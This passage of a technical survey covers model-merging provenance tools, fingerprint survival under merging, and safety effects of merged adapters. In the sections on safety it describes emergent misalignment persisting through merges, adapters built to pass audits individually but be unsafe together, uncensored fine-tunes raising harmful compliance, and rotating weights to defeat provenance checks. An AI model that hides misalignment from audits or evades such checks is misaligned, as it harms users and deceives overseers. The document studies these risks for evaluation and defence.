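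The argument is more doubtful for TIES. In the four-weight example from the previous section, TIES treated the tariff and letters adapters equally and produced (5, 5, 0, 0). A least-squares fit to that result gives the tariff adapter a share of 1.06 and the letters adapter 0.11, because TIES kept the tariff adapter's change in the one place where the two conflicted. Over half a million samples, such conflicts may favor each parent about equally, but they wouldn't if one parent's changes were consistently larger.

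### Tests on models with known parents

To test the ancestry verdicts, Bin Adil and Aamir collected 15 models whose publishers had documented their parents in technical reports, release notes or similar records. They set aside two that they expected the tool to leave unresolved. The tool compared each of the other 13 with eight candidate parents and always ranked the true parent first. None of 107 unrelated pairs reached the 0.90 threshold.

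The test is small, however. A tool that found the right parent only 80% of the time would still get 13 out of 13 about once in 18 attempts. A tool with a 2.5% false-positive rate would get through 107 independent pairs without an error about once in 15 attempts. On a registry as large as Hugging Face, even that rate would produce many false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir, who tested their own tool, ask readers to take the result as "no errors at this scale". They published their data and code, so anyone can repeat the tests.

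They also write that no score fell in the inconclusive range between 0.50 and 0.90, but their table gives 0.66 for the highest-scoring unrelated pair. That score isn't a false positive by their definition, but a suspicious reader could easily read a "suggestive" result as an accusation.

The 107 pairs also exclude close relatives. For example, Zephyr-7B descends from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B, and its similarity to version 0.3 doesn't count as an error because the two versions are related. This is fair in a test of ancestry, but the most damaging adapter in the audit involved this kind of mix-up, between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. When two versions score within 0.03 of each other, the tool reports a tie.

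One of the two models set aside was SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool returned "no match", with a note that the number of layers differed. Someone who saw only "no match" would wrongly conclude that SOLAR has no known parent.

Only two of the published tests recover a merge recipe from the actual parents. NeuralPipe-7B is a slerp merge of two Mistral fine-tunes whose maker varied the shares from layer to layer. In the attention matrices, one parent's share goes from 0 in the first layer through 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 in the last. The curve is reversed in the MLP matrices, the other main part of each layer. Fitting each layer separately recovered both curves, with a correlation of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the MLP. The only visible error was in the first MLP layer, where the parents are nearly identical and no method could separate their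 shares. For the whole model, the mixture improved on the best single parent by 78%, and the tool reported a merge.

Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes by DARE and TIES. Its maker published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, with a largest error of 0.011. The published weights are nearly equal, so guessing one third for each parent would also have come close, with a largest error of 0.033.

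Even so, the tool labelled Monarch "ambiguous" and did not certify a merge. The main reason is the noise that DARE adds. Monarch's maker kept 60% of each parent's changes. For a change of size $\delta$, this produces noise with a standard deviation of

$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.6}} \approx 0.82\,\delta,$$

which is almost as large as the change itself. No weighted average of the parents can reproduce this noise, so the improvement over the best single parent was only 21.9%. Two of the parents also have task vectors with a correlation of 0.987, which makes it hard to separate their shares and triggers a warning.

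A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Monarch scored below the 25% that an ordinary fine-tune can reach, so any threshold low enough to include Monarch would also include models that are not merges. The tool estimated the shares well but could not show from the residual that a merge had taken place.

### Missing candidates and disguised weights

The tool has to be given a list of candidate ancestors. Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch. When they listed Monarch and two decoys, the tool correctly assigned Monarch a share of 1.000. When they left out Monarch and listed more distant ancestors, it spread the shares among those ancestors and gave one of them 0.44, though it did not label the result a merge.

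The initial scan compares a model with a database of 37 foundation models and flags a merge only if it finds ancestors from different families. It therefore misses merges among fine-tunes of the same base, which are the usual kind.

Collecting more merges of the same parents doesn't necessarily help either. In *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts*, Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, in which many participants each train a model on a different mixture of tasks. They prove that if every model contains at least some of every ingredient, a different set of ingredients could have produced exactly the same models. Even in the toy case, (10.5, 11) could be an equal merge of (11, 10) and (10, 12) or of (10.8, 10.4) and (10.2, 11.6).

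The tool cannot detect distillation, because the student model inherits no weights from its teacher. If HonestAGI had accused Huawei of distilling Qwen, comparing the models' weights could not have confirmed or refuted the charge.

A copier can also disguise the weights. An attention layer compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ by calculating $q \cdot k$. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k,$$

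so rotating both vectors makes no difference to the result. Someone can build such a rotation into the weights, which changes nearly every number in the query and key matrices but none of the model's answers. The sampled weights then no longer match the original's.

Rotation does not change singular values, so modelDNA compares those too. If the singular values match but the weights don't, the mismatch is a warning sign. But singular values can't replace the samples when estimating shares, because the regression needs corresponding weights from each model. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers thought were robust, and they don't claim that modelDNA works against someone prepared to retrain a model on a large scale.

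For the freight company, ordinary compression may be a bigger obstacle than deliberate disguise. At 4 bits per weight or fewer, the rounding errors are about as large as the changes from a light fine-tune. The tool can still identify the base model, but it can't distinguish a fine-tuned copy from one that was only compressed. An adapter that makes small changes could easily go undetected.

### Fingerprints that survive a merge

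modelDNA needs access to the weights. An owner who suspects that a paid online service contains a merged copy of their model can only send it prompts and read the answers. The owner can prepare for this by planting a fingerprint, which means training the model before release to respond to certain prompts in a particular way.

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by training it to give slightly unusual answers to ordinary-looking prompts. To choose an answer, they rank the model's possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to at least 0.8, and pick one of the next three at random. Such an answer is sensible enough that learning it hardly affects the model, but other models seldom give it. They planted 24,576 of these fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant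 loss of ability.

For the merging test they used a model with 1,024 fingerprints and averaged its weights with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or the original Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of the fingerprinted model | Surviving after merging with Instruct (%) | Surviving after merging with the original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1 | 96.1 |
| 0.7 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| 0.5 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
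| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Whether the survivors prove anything depends on how often an innocent model would give the same answers. Nasery and colleagues assume at worst a one-in-three chance per prompt, because they chose each answer from three tokens. With $M$ fingerprints and $k$ possible answers for each, the probability that an innocent model gives more than $m$ matches is then at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m - \frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

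for any $m$ above $M/k$. Here $M/k$ is about 341. At a share of 0.5 in the merge with Instruct, about 626 fingerprints survive, and the bound is below $10^{-68}$. At a share of 0.2 only about 109 survive, fewer than an innocent model might match in the worst case, so the formula offers no guarantee. In practice, innocent models match much less often than one time in three, and 109 matches might still be good evidence, but the owner would have to show this by testing other models.

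Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, got far worse results with the same kind of fingerprint. They merged fingerprinted models with other people's fine-tunes in equal shares, using TIES with and without DARE, and at most 4.1% of the fingerprints survived. On Llama-3-8B, 88.2% of the fingerprints worked before the merge and none worked after it. Nasery and colleagues had tested only plain averaging and slerp, and only with Meta's own versions of the model. Survival evidently depends on the merge rule and the other model, as well as on each model's share of the merge.

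Hong and colleagues propose spreading the owner's name over many questions so that no single answer is critical. They encode an eight-character name as 24 symbols, and each symbol as eight questions with two acceptable answers. The original model already gives the required answer to about half of the 192 questions, and an edit to one layer changes its answers to the rest. Because 16 of the 24 symbols are redundant, the owner can recover the name even when eight symbols are wrong. They recovered the name in all 12 merges they tried, including those where the fingerprinted model had a nominal share of only 20%.

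Those shares may be misleading, however. For CTCC, another method in the comparison, fingerprint survival on Llama-3.2-3B under TIES rose from 6.3% to 36.8% when the fingerprinted model's share fell from 50% to 20%, the opposite of what one would expect. In *MERGEPRINT*, Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2025) also design fingerprints to resist merging. According to Nasery and colleagues, the method simulates a merge while planting the fingerprint.

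None of this helps an owner whose unmarked model is already public. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, leave the model unaltered and search for additions to multiple-choice questions that make it switch to an answer it would otherwise be unlikely to give. They then check whether the suspect model switches too. On four model families, the average AUC was 0.986, where 1 means the test separates derived from independent models perfectly and 0.5 is no better than chance. Like the planted fingerprints, this is evidence that a model is present, but it doesn't directly measure its share of the merge.

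### Where an adapter came from

Adapters may carry evidence of their origin even when nobody has deliberately marked them. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) trained 168 adapters, three for each combination of eight image-recognition tasks and seven versions of CLIP, a type of model that relates images to text. Adapters from separate runs on the same base model and task had an average cosine similarity of 0.424. For adapters trained on the same task but different base models, the average was about 0.0002.

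They trace this to the symmetry that also makes disguise possible. The internal coordinates of a model's attention layers can be arranged in many equivalent ways, and models trained separately from scratch end up with different arrangements. Two adapters may therefore learn the same task but change the weights in unrelated directions. Kawamoto and colleagues calculate that if the arrangements are independent and random, the typical cosine similarity for models of this size should be at most about 0.0074.

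A simple way to find an adapter's base model is therefore to compare the adapter with others of known origin and choose the base model whose adapters are most similar to it on average. This method was right for all 168 adapters, even when the reference adapters came from different tasks. Methods that used only the size of the changes or their singular values were right about a quarter of the time when the tasks differed.

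A check like this could catch some adapters whose configuration files name the wrong base, which the audit cannot catch by comparing names. But it may not help with neighbouring versions such as Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. The explanation depends on the base models having independent internal arrangements, and versions of one model may well share theirs.

Recognising one particular adapter inside a merge is harder. Kawamoto and colleagues combined two, four or seven adapters, compressed the result and tested whether a registered adapter was among them. The test perfectly separated mixtures that contained the adapter from mixtures that simply lacked it, but it was much less reliable when they replaced the adapter with one from another training run on the same base model and task. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected the registered adapter in only 52% of the mixtures that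 contained it.

These are all vision models, and each mixture combined adapters from different base models, whereas the freight company adds its adapters to a single base model. But the difficulty of telling apart similar adapters that were trained separately would matter in a licence dispute. If a competitor trained its own tariff adapter on the same base model and the same codes, a high similarity score would not show whether the company had merged the competitor's adapter or the university group's.

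## Behaviours that appear or vanish when adapters are merged

The freight company could keep a perfect record of which adapters it merged, and in what proportions, and still not know how the composite will behave. Testing each adapter alone takes much less work than testing every combination, but the results only sometimes carry over to the merge. Whether they do depends on what else is in the mixture and on how the modules join.

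### One bad ingredient

Chat models usually refuse plainly harmful requests because their developers trained them to. In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues found that merging well-aligned models with a poorly aligned one, which lacks this training or has lost its effects, can produce an unsafe model.

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They merged each of three base models with either a harmless mathematics adapter or an "uncensored" fine-tune, whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse. Using four merge rules and five strengths, they produced 120 merged models and sent each one 400 harmful requests.

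Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 20% of the requests. Merging in the mathematics adapter lowered this to as little as 9%, and merging in the uncensored fine-tune raised it to as much as 61%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the same pattern, going from 17% to 7% with the adapter and to 54% with the fine-tune. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 already complied with 48%, and either module raised this to between 51% and 65%. Rates differed by at most 3.5 points between merge rules, so the choice of module and base model mattered far more than the choice of rule. The mathematics adapter's apparent benefit came mostly from a scoring error on requests for copyrighted text.

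All these requests were fixed in advance. When Ma and colleagues used an automated attack that adapts its prompts to the model, the mathematics merges on Qwen complied 28% to 38% of the time, and those on Llama at most 12%. Both had looked safe on the fixed requests. But compliance also rose from 24% to 48% under the same attack for Qwen with nothing merged into it, so the Qwen merges seem to have inherited the weakness from the base model.

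Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) found that merging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduces the loss of safety from fine-tuning. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging instruction-tuned models back toward their untuned bases lowered their safety scores on a toxicity test to about the level of the bases, but hardly changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. Some newer merging rules, such as *AlignMerge* (2025), constrain the merged model to stay close to a safety-trained model.

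### Behaviours that nobody trained for

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code, without mentioning that the code is insecure, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) asked whether such behaviours, which were never a training target, survive a merge.

Zhou and Rodolà used four public adapters, two for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter was trained to give bad medical advice and the other to give risky financial advice. All four had also become broadly misaligned. To measure the broad behaviour, they asked eight general questions, on topics such as boredom and ruling the world. To measure the trained behaviour, they asked eight parallel questions set in the adapter's own field. The question about boredom, for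 example, became one about being bored while waiting in a hospital or a bank. A language model judged the answers, and a human who checked 62 of them agreed with its judgement on 90%.

They then mixed each adapter with a partner:

$$\Delta W(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta W_{\text{adapter}} + \lambda\,\Delta W_{\text{partner}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the partner's share. In most experiments, the partner was first rescaled so that it changed each weight matrix by the same total amount as the adapter did. Otherwise a 30% share of a large adapter could outweigh a 70% share of a small one.

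The main measure is retention, the part of a behaviour that remains after mixing:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{score after mixing} - \text{floor}}{\text{score before mixing} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor is the base model's own score. It is zero for misalignment, but on a yes-or-no test, guessing gets 50%. If the score on such a test falls from 90% to 80%, retention is 75%, because 30 of the 40 points above chance remain.

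### Shared behaviours survive

The medical and financial adapters were trained to produce different behaviours, but both cause the same broad misalignment. The table shows how much of this misalignment remains after the two are merged and, for comparison, after a merge with a benign adapter (one trained for an unrelated, harmless task).

| Model and partner | 10% partner | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
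| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

(With a misaligned partner, 100% is the rate one would get by blending the two parents' rates in proportion. With a benign partner, it is the rate of the undiluted adapter.)

A toy example shows why merging can preserve a change that both adapters share. Suppose the medical adapter changes three weights by (4, 0, 2) and the financial adapter changes them by (0, 4, 2). Suppose also that the first weight produces bad medical advice, the second bad financial advice, and the third broad misalignment. Averaging the adapters gives (2, 2, 2), which halves the changes behind each kind of bad advice but keeps the shared change in full. Averaging the medical adapter with a benign one that doesn't change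 these weights gives (2, 0, 1), which halves the misalignment change too.

There is some evidence that misalignment in real models has a common direction, though it isn't stored in a single weight. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Rodolà, found that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on one direction in the model's internal activations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also reports a partly shared subspace.

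An equal merge with a benign partner left only 1% of the misalignment, whereas the toy example suggests it would leave half. The relationship between the size of the change and the behaviour is strongly non-linear, so a module's share in a merge is a poor estimate of how much of its behaviour remains.

### A skill that no merge reproduced

Zhou and Rodolà used activation oracles to study the opposite case, a skill that neither parent has much of. These oracles are adapters that read another model's internal activations and answer questions about them. One had learned to classify activations, another had learned to answer questions about system prompts, and a third had been trained on both tasks.

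None of the oracles had practised the test task, which was to extract a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. On Qwen3-8B, the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%, so even the sum of their scores would be lower than the joint oracle's. Merges of the two scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge retained 53% of the joint oracle's performance on secret words, but 84% of its performance on classification, which it had been trained to do.

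To find out what was missing, they looked for the weighted sum of the two single-task oracles that comes closest to the joint one:

$$\Delta W_{\text{joint}} \approx \alpha\,\Delta W_{\text{classify}} + \beta\,\Delta W_{\text{answer}}$$

modelDNA uses this kind of least-squares fit to estimate shares. The fit here captured only 37% of the joint oracle's squared norm, and 30% for the corresponding oracles on Gemma-2-9B. Choosing separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each weight matrix raised these figures to 40% and 33%.

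A large remainder is weak evidence on its own. Kawamoto and colleagues trained adapters in separate runs on the same base and task, and the average cosine similarity suggests that two of these adapters would capture only about 18% of each other's squared norm. The fitted sum's behaviour is better evidence. The sum scored 9.7% on secret words and the remainder alone scored zero, but gradually adding the remainder back to the sum raised the score in nearly a straight line to 23.7%. The end point was guaranteed, because the sum plus the whole remainder is the joint oracle.

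Zhou and Rodolà conclude that merging cannot create such a skill. Their experiments support this for weighted sums, and TIES did no better, but the experiments can't rule out every merge rule.

### The broad behaviour fades first

With a benign partner, the broad misalignment faded faster than the bad advice. At a partner share of 40%, the medical adapter on Qwen retained 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven shares, the trained behaviour survived significantly better than the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The count was the same on Llama with mathematics and retrieval adapters as partners. With different cut-offs for the judge, there were still 19 to 22 significant differences, all in the same direction.

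The consistency is impressive, but each set has only eight questions, and the comparisons reuse them. Zhou and Rodolà also wrote the financial questions themselves, and they advise readers uneasy about this to rely mainly on the medical results.

This makes a merged model look safer than it is. A reviewer who asked the 40% merge only general questions would find a tenth of the original misalignment and might approve a model that still gives more than a third as much bad medical advice as the original. The reviewer also couldn't conclude that the suspicious adapter was absent from the merge.

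Zhou and Rodolà think the trained behaviour, giving bad advice, lasts longer than the broad misalignment because the adapter stores it more redundantly. When they kept a random 60% of an adapter's changes, about 30% of the bad advice survived on Qwen and 20% on Llama, but never more than about 10% of the broad misalignment. Keeping the largest quarter of the changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment on Qwen, while a random quarter preserved none.

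The merge rule also affects how much of a behaviour survives. At a partner share of 10% on Qwen, plain linear mixing retained 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES retained 48%. TIES did well in the audit of public adapters, where staying close to the base model was enough. A rule that removes much of what the adapters contribute will score well on such a test, but it will also weaken behaviours that someone wanted to add.

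### What an audit of one module can tell

Zhou and Rodolà infer that an audit of one module describes the merge only when the rest of the mixture shares the audited behaviour. Their table supports this for adapters of matched size merged in roughly equal shares. But when a benign partner made up only 10% of the merge, more than three quarters of the misalignment remained, so the audit was still fairly accurate.

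The size of the changes can matter more than whether the modules share a behaviour. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT, one to grade medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse harmful requests. They then merged the two in equal shares.

| Model | Correct grades (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
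|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusing model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The grading model hardly ever refused anything, so the two models did not share this behaviour. Under Zhou and Rodolà's rule, an audit of the refusing model should therefore have been a poor guide to the merged model, but nearly all of the refusals survived. Choudhary and colleagues point to the size of the refusing model's changes, which were four to five times as large as the grading model's in every layer. The two task vectors were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity 0.011), but this did not protect the grading skill.

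Training set size doesn't fully explain the result. The refusing model had trained on about 29 times as many examples, but when its training set was cut to match, three of the four merge rules still left grading accuracy at 10.5% or less. The grading score is also hard to interpret. Guessing among the four levels would get about 25%, but the base model got 0.3%, presumably because it didn't answer in the required form. A merged model that refused to grade a request would fail in the same way, whether or not it could still recognise the harm.

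Zhou and Rodolà saw the effect of size when they left a retrieval adapter at its natural scale and a 10% share of it removed both the broad misalignment and the bad advice. An audit record would therefore be more useful if it included the norm of the module's changes, which *Audit Before You Merge* already calculates for another purpose.

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) shows that people can make adapters that pass safety checks individually but are unsafe together, so it is not enough for every module to pass the same audit.

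The inference may also hold only for adapters. Zhou and Rodolà did not merge fully fine-tuned models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that training an adapter on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning did not.

### Predicting side effects before combining

Ma and colleagues propose a check that uses only the weights. It compares a task vector with the directions in which a refusal-removed copy of the base model differs from the original. A large overlap suggests that the vector will weaken refusals. The check distinguished refusal-removing fine-tunes from ordinary skills only when those fine-tunes were made with the same recipe as the reference copy. Ma and colleagues recommend using it to decide which merges to test first.

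Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, made a more ambitious prediction about modules of a very different kind. A coding agent wrote them directly as new weights, without training on examples. Each module adds attention heads and neurons inside the existing layers and handles one narrow task, such as multiplying long numbers or tracking objects as people swap them. A gate switches the module on when the prompt has the form of its task. In simplified form, with two modules, a layer's output becomes

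$$h + g_1 m_1 + g_2 m_2,$$

where $h$ is the original output, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the modules' contributions, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are their gates. On ordinary text both gates are meant to be exactly zero, which leaves $h$.

To measure side effects, Rivadeneira Quintero compared the next-token probabilities with and without each module at about a million positions in Wikipedia text. The measure was the KL divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. The prediction rule was to add up the modules' divergences,

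$$\text{KL}_{\text{composite}} = \sum_i \text{KL}_i,$$

and to assume no effect on a panel of 23 other tests. Rivadeneira Quintero sealed the prediction before combining the modules.

Each candidate module also had to pass an admission test, in which it ran together with the modules already chosen. It was rejected if any answer changed on any module's practice problems, including its own. Rivadeneira Quintero introduced this rule after an early module's gate opened at every line break and disrupted the tracking module.

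Five modules passed for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and four for Gemma-3-1B-it. The Qwen composite's score on the BBH reasoning tasks rose from 19.95 to 41.05, and Gemma's rose from 10.25 to 32.86. A Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters as the 1.5B model scored 35.01. The measured divergence was zero for both composites, as predicted, and both gave the same answers as the unmodified models on all 15,845 questions from five other tests. Adding the modules did not change Qwen's most likely next token at any position, whereas running the unmodified model at a higher numerical precision changed it at 237 of every 10,000 positions.

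The rule clearly succeeded here, but the test was easy because every chosen module had a divergence of zero, so the prediction was a sum of zeros. The sum could be wrong for modules with nonzero divergences because, for small changes, divergence grows with the square of the shift in the model's preferences. If two modules each shift a preference by $\delta$ in the same direction, the result is proportional to $(2\delta)^2 = 4\delta^2$, twice the predicted $2\delta^2$. If they shift it in opposite directions, the true result is zero.

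A module can have zero divergence on Wikipedia text and still impair the model on other tasks. One such multiplication module for Gemma lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points. It was one of four modules, out of 45, that failed the side-effect checks, and none of the four was used in a composite.

The multiplication modules also show why the admission test was necessary. All five for Gemma scored 100% when tested alone, and three passed every side-effect check. But none could be combined with the tracking modules, because either the multiplication module stopped giving its answers or the tracking answers changed. Testing the modules separately had predicted the effects on unrelated material, and only testing them together revealed the conflict between the two tasks.

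Even so, these composites are an exception to Zhou and Rodolà's inference. The modules don't share one another's skills, yet audits of the modules that passed admission described the composite well. This is probably because a gated module can interfere with others only where its gate opens. An ordinary adapter changes the weights for every input, so its effects can combine with another adapter's on any input.

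A module's narrowness seems to matter more than its size here. The multiplication module in the Qwen composite can hold about 104 million numbers, many of them zero. An ordinary adapter that Rivadeneira Quintero trained on the same practice material had a divergence of 0.13 on Qwen and 1.18 on Gemma. It solved at most 2.1% of the long multiplications that the written modules got right.

The drawback is that the modules depend on how prompts are worded. When Rivadeneira Quintero rephrased the navigation problems, the Gemma composite's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 78.3%. Prompts that only resemble a task can also open a gate, which a test on Wikipedia text would not reveal.

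## FlexOlmo: experts trained apart and kept apart inside one model

FlexOlmo is a language model made of experts that different organisations can train on data they never share. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it in July 2025. The experts remain separate blocks in the finished model because their weights are never added or averaged, so whoever runs the model can delete any of them. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* promises data owners that they can deactivate their contribution at any time and receive attribution whenever the model uses it. The deactivation promise is fairly sound, but attribution is harder because a record of which experts the model used doesn't show what they contributed to the answer.

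### How the experts learn to fit together

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which processes each token separately. An expert in FlexOlmo is a set of feedforward networks, one for each layer. The experts share everything else. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

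1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text and gives every data owner a copy.
2. The owner duplicates the feedforward networks. One copy, the public expert, stays frozen, and so do the attention layers. The owner trains the other copy on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. The router needs an entry for the new expert, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. To get a starting value, the owner runs 1,000 private documents through a separate model that turns each one into such a list, and averages the lists. Training then adjusts the entry along with the expert, while the public expert's entry stays frozen.
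4. Whoever assembles the model puts the experts side by side and stacks their router entries into one table.

The owners never see one another's experts, but the experts work together because each was trained to work with the same frozen public expert. When Shi and colleagues left out this part of the training, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

In this procedure, each router entry learns only to distinguish its owner's data from public text, and its scores aren't compared with those of other owners' entries until assembly. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative constant to each private expert's score, so that the router selects that expert only for inputs that clearly suit it. They can also tune the router entries briefly after assembly, using public documents that resemble each owner's private ones.

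### One token and three experts

Suppose the university group and the hobbyist had each trained an expert of this kind instead of an adapter, and the model is processing a digit in a tariff code. In each layer, the router multiplies each expert's entry by the token's current list of numbers, position by position, and adds up the products to get a score. Say the scores are 2.0 for the tariff expert, 1.0 for the public expert and 0.5 for the letters expert, and the layer uses the best two. The softmax function turns their scores into shares:

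$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.73 \ \text{(tariff)}, \qquad \frac{e^{1}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} \approx 0.27 \ \text{(public)}$$

Real experts return thousands of numbers, but suppose each returns a single number, 10 for the tariff expert and 4 for the public expert. The layer's output is then $0.73 \times 10 + 0.27 \times 4 \approx 8.4$.

Now the company deletes the tariff expert and its router entry. No other stored number changes. The best two are now the public and letters experts:

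$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.62 \ \text{(public)}, \qquad \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{1}+e^{0.5}} \approx 0.38 \ \text{(letters)}$$

If the letters expert returns 1, the output is $0.62 \times 4 + 0.38 \times 1 \approx 2.9$.

So the deletion removes the expert cleanly, but it also changes how the remaining experts are used. The letters expert, which took no part in processing this token before, now supplies 38% of the mixture. The changed output also goes to the next layer, where it may change which experts the router selects.

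### Size and scores

The full model has the public expert and seven private ones. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion for each token, with four of the eight experts active. By subtraction, each private expert adds about 4.3 billion parameters, far more than the adapters in the earlier sections. Ai2 trained all seven itself, on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stand in for private collections, and no outside owner took part.

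Shi and colleagues compared methods on a smaller version with four experts:

| Model | Average score over 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Plain average of the separately trained models' weights | 39.6 |
| Weighted average of the weights | 42.2 |
| Weighted average of the models' outputs | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same compute and half the data | 46.3 |
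| Joint training, same data and twice the compute | 51.5 |

The model with separate experts therefore scored 3.7 points lower than one trained on all the pooled data with twice the compute. It beat every form of merging, but an averaged model takes less compute to run because it stays at 7 billion parameters.

The full model averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The paper reports an average relative gain of 41%, but the increase between these two averages is about 24%. The full model sometimes scores lower than its best expert does alone. On the coding tasks, it scored 17.2, while the code expert scored 21.0.

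### Taking an expert out

Shi and colleagues tested removal by deleting the news expert. The model got worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. In an interview quoted in Ai2's newsletter (Ai2, 2025), its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, said an owner could opt out "without any major damage at inference time".

Removing the news expert was an easy test in one respect, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing without one, and the full composite scored only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would have been a harder test, since the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the composite scored 48.5.

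Shi and colleagues also claim that removing an expert is guaranteed to remove all of its owner's data. For the untuned model, this follows from the design, because the private data shaped only the expert and its router entry. Router tuning weakens the guarantee slightly. A classifier trained to tell the owner's data from public text selects the public documents used for tuning, and the tuning adjusts every expert's router entry, so the remaining entries keep a faint influence from the deleted owner's data. Keeping the untuned entries preserves the strict guarantee, with a loss of about one point.

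The guarantee also covers only copies of the model from which the expert has been deleted. Ai2 published the model on Hugging Face, and an owner who withdraws can't remove the expert from copies that other people have already downloaded.

### Can someone extract the private text?

An owner who contributes an expert keeps the documents but hands over weights trained on them. Shi and colleagues tested how much of the text could be recovered from those weights. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens for each one. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original text.

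The attack extracted 0.7% of the documents, or about 70, from FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert. The public model had never seen the data but still reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. The rate was 1.6% for an ordinary single model trained on the mathematics data. To check that the attack worked, the researchers overfitted a model by training it 100 times on a small dataset, and extracted 60%.

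Ai2's announcement gives the 0.7% and the 60% but leaves out the 1.6%. That figure matters because someone with the weights could run the mathematics expert without the others diluting it, and the rate might then be closer to 1.6%, though nobody measured it. The other experts probably leak less, because this one saw its data three times instead of once. For sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend differentially private training, which formally limits how much any one record can affect the weights, but they did not try it.

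### What a routing record shows

FlexOlmo preserves much more of a module's identity than a merge does. The composite contains each expert's block of weights exactly as its owner delivered it, so the owner's hash for that block still matches unless someone compresses or converts the weights. Tuning the router changes its entries, so they need a separate hash. The blocks don't include their owners' names, so someone still has to record which block came from whom.

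The router also calculates each active expert's share. With four active experts in each of 32 layers, a full log contains 128 shares per token. Shi and colleagues found that mathematics text tends to activate the mathematics expert, the public expert is often active, and the combination of active experts varies from layer to layer.

A log of this kind is the obvious basis for the attribution Ai2 promises, but a large share doesn't mean the expert determined the answer. If all three experts in the toy case had returned 10, the tariff expert would still have had a share of 73%, but deleting it would not have changed the answer.

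Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, checked how often this matters in practice. They used OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which each have 60 or more small experts per layer, all trained jointly. At 200 token positions in each tested layer, they compared removing the active expert with the highest routing weight to removing the one with the lowest, measuring how much each removal worsened the model's prediction of the next token. If routing weight reflects importance, removing the highest-weighted expert should worsen the prediction more.

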